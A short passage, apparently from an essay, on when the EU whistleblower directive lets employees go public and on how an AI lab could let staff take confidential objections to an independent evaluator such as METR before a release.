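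The EU directive is clearer about when employees can go public. They can do so if they reported the problem to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. They can also go straight to the public if the authorities are unlikely to deal with the problem or would expose them to retaliation. But according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, member states have put this option into their own laws differently, often with restrictions that make it a last resort.

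A lab could reduce employees' need to go public by agreeing in advance on an outsider who can hear confidential objections. None of the American laws or proposals clearly protects reports to an independent evaluator such as METR, and the dispute over the October 2026 dismissals was partly about contacts with METR. A contract could allow Omar to take a written objection to a named evaluator if the board hadn't answered it before the release. The evaluator would sign the same confidentiality agreement as the staff, and could tell the board whether it thought his objection had merit.
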